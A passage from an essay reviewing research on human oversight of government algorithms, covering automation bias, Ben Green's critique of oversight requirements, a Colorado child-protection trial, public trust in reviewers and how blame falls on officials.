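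It can be reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with long experience. But an official who checks a program against his own experience catches only the errors that surprise him. If the program and the official both underestimate back pain in young women, a young woman claiming for it gets two refusals that look like independent confirmation of each other.

Newer work suggests that officials ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (April 2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0 percent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Whatever helped the cadets resist incorrect advice did not seem to make them more willing to accept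 correct advice.

American judges have the final say when they are given risk scores, which are algorithms' predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research published mainly between 2010 and 2025 and found that judges often overrode the scores, and that introducing them had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Little research shows when overrides improve a decision. In a randomised trial reported by Ben-Michael (2024) in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, giving a judge the algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate.

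People may still defer to algorithms in other settings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias also occurs with current AI tools, for instance in medical diagnosis, and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

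Frequent overrides don't prove that oversight is good either, since they can add more errors than they remove. On a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy only if the program was wrong in more than half of the cases the official overturns. If the program gets one claim in ten wrong, a caseworker who overturned its decisions at random would add about nine errors for every one corrected.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

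Ben Green of the University of Michigan used such evidence to make a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

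Each approach has a weakness. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign them. Discretion helps only if officials use it well. In several American jurisdictions, judges have used it to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they did so more often when the defendant was Black. Under rules on meaningful oversight, officials are supposed to understand the program and weigh all the other evidence, but studies have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations and that automation bias persists after training. Some regulators also treat an official who nearly always agrees with the program as a rubber stamp, which encourages overrides that may well be mistaken.

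On this account, the root problem is that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions.

Green's main conclusion from this is that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a bad system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence Eric Loomis had appealed, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it raises the same worries about error and bias that led the court to require discretion.

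Oversight also shifts responsibility downwards. After a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had said that the system, used alone, would be wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the companies had far more influence than the detective over whether Detroit used it.

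Governments have continued to rely on human review since Green wrote. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* notes that American states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are strengthening their rules on public-sector AI, including duties of human review. It objects that these duties don't show whether reviewers can scrutinise anything, since a system introduced to save time also encourages staff to defer to it.

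### Designing review so that it works

The best reply to Green is that an agency can design the human review, test it, and use the algorithm only if the test succeeds. Green accepts that research has not yet settled how good oversight can become. He mentions some promising methods, such as asking officials for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, or requiring them to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval to override it.

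The best evidence for the reply comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

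Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, though this result was barely statistically significant. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who were not, without investigating more families overall. They did not simply follow the score.

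Several features of the trial may explain this success. The workers had trained with examples in which following the score would be a mistake. They heard the whole report read out before anyone looked up the score, and they had to agree on a decision. Above all, they knew about the new allegation, which the program had no access to. Because the program worked mainly from a family's past contact with the agency, a child with no record could get a low score even if a teacher had just reported clear signs of sexual abuse. In that case, the team would know to investigate.

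A caseworker who sees only the data that the benefit program has already processed has no such advantage. For his review to work the same way, he would need more information, for example from a phone call with the worker.

The trial only partly supports the reply to Green. It compared teams that had a score with teams that had none, so it shows that an algorithm can improve officials' decisions. It could not directly test whether officials improve on the algorithm, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead used simulations, which suggest that the teams did better than the score would have done by itself. An evaluation that Green cites, of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

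Even if human review worked, it would not answer all of Green's objections. If a system is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of police facial recognition, careful oversight by an official only makes it harder to oppose. Green therefore proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they publish their reasons and evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval from the public or an elected body. The Colorado trial is close to the kind of evidence he asks for. He objects to laws that assume oversight works without such a test.

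### What the public knows about the reviewer

Human involvement reassures people even when they cannot see what the human does. In Aoki's Japanese experiment, simply telling people that humans remained involved raised their trust. *Human oversight of AI* (2026), an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but limited evidence that the human reduces its risks. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor could neither explain nor change it.

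To find out how much of this trust depends on the quality of the review, researchers would have to describe good and bad reviewers and compare the ratings, which very few have done. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much effort the human made, as did Chen and colleagues. But no experiment on government decisions seems to have told respondents how many minutes officials have for each case, how often they overrule the program, or whether they have been trained to find its errors.

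Most acceptance figures therefore measure approval of a reviewer whom respondents had to imagine. If they pictured a careful official with time to read the file, their approval may not extend to one who approves four hundred cases a day. The figures could also understate acceptance, because cynical respondents may assume that the reviewer approves everything and would think better of the arrangement if they learned that the caseworker spends twenty minutes on each claim.

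A simple experiment could settle which it is. One group would read only that a caseworker makes the final decision. A second would read that the caseworker has twenty minutes per claim and catches seven in ten of the program's errors, and a third that he has one minute and catches one in ten. If the first group's ratings matched the second's, people would be giving agencies credit for a careful review that may not exist. The share of errors caught is more informative than the share of decisions overturned, because a caseworker who overturns 1 percent of decisions may be inattentive or may be supervising a program that makes few errors.

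### Who gets the blame

Legal scholars have worried that an algorithm would give officials an excuse. A judge who follows a risk score can point to it if the defendant reoffends, while a judge who ignores it has to explain why. Officials would have good reason to defer to an algorithm if the public blamed them less for doing so.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this in the United States. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison, so the judge had either followed the advice or rejected it.

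Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. The first study pooled 923 people surveyed in June 2021 with a second sample of 1,842. Respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale's length. They also blamed a judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice more than one who had decided alone, by about 6 percent of the scale, and the two figures did not differ significantly. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. A further study of 1,423 people in March 2022 found differences in the same direction, but they were too small to distinguish from chance.

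Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. Those who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment assigned more blame. Respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more for rejecting the advice than those with the least trust did.

The results conflict with those of Tao, Wan and Wen, whose Chinese respondents, surveyed before October 2024, assigned less blame for a public error when an AI had assisted. The studies differ in country and also in the kind of case, since it is easier to hold one judge responsible for a death than to find the culprit in an agency. The American scenario also covers only a mistaken release. Ozer and colleagues could not test the mistake of jailing someone unnecessarily, because nobody can know whether a person in jail would have offended if released.

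The American findings are a warning for officials. Respondents held the judge responsible because they believed the judge's final say was real, and the Detroit case shows that managers can take the same view when it benefits them. People would probably still blame a caseworker with one minute per claim for wrongly refusing the warehouse worker, as long as they believed he had enough time to read her file.
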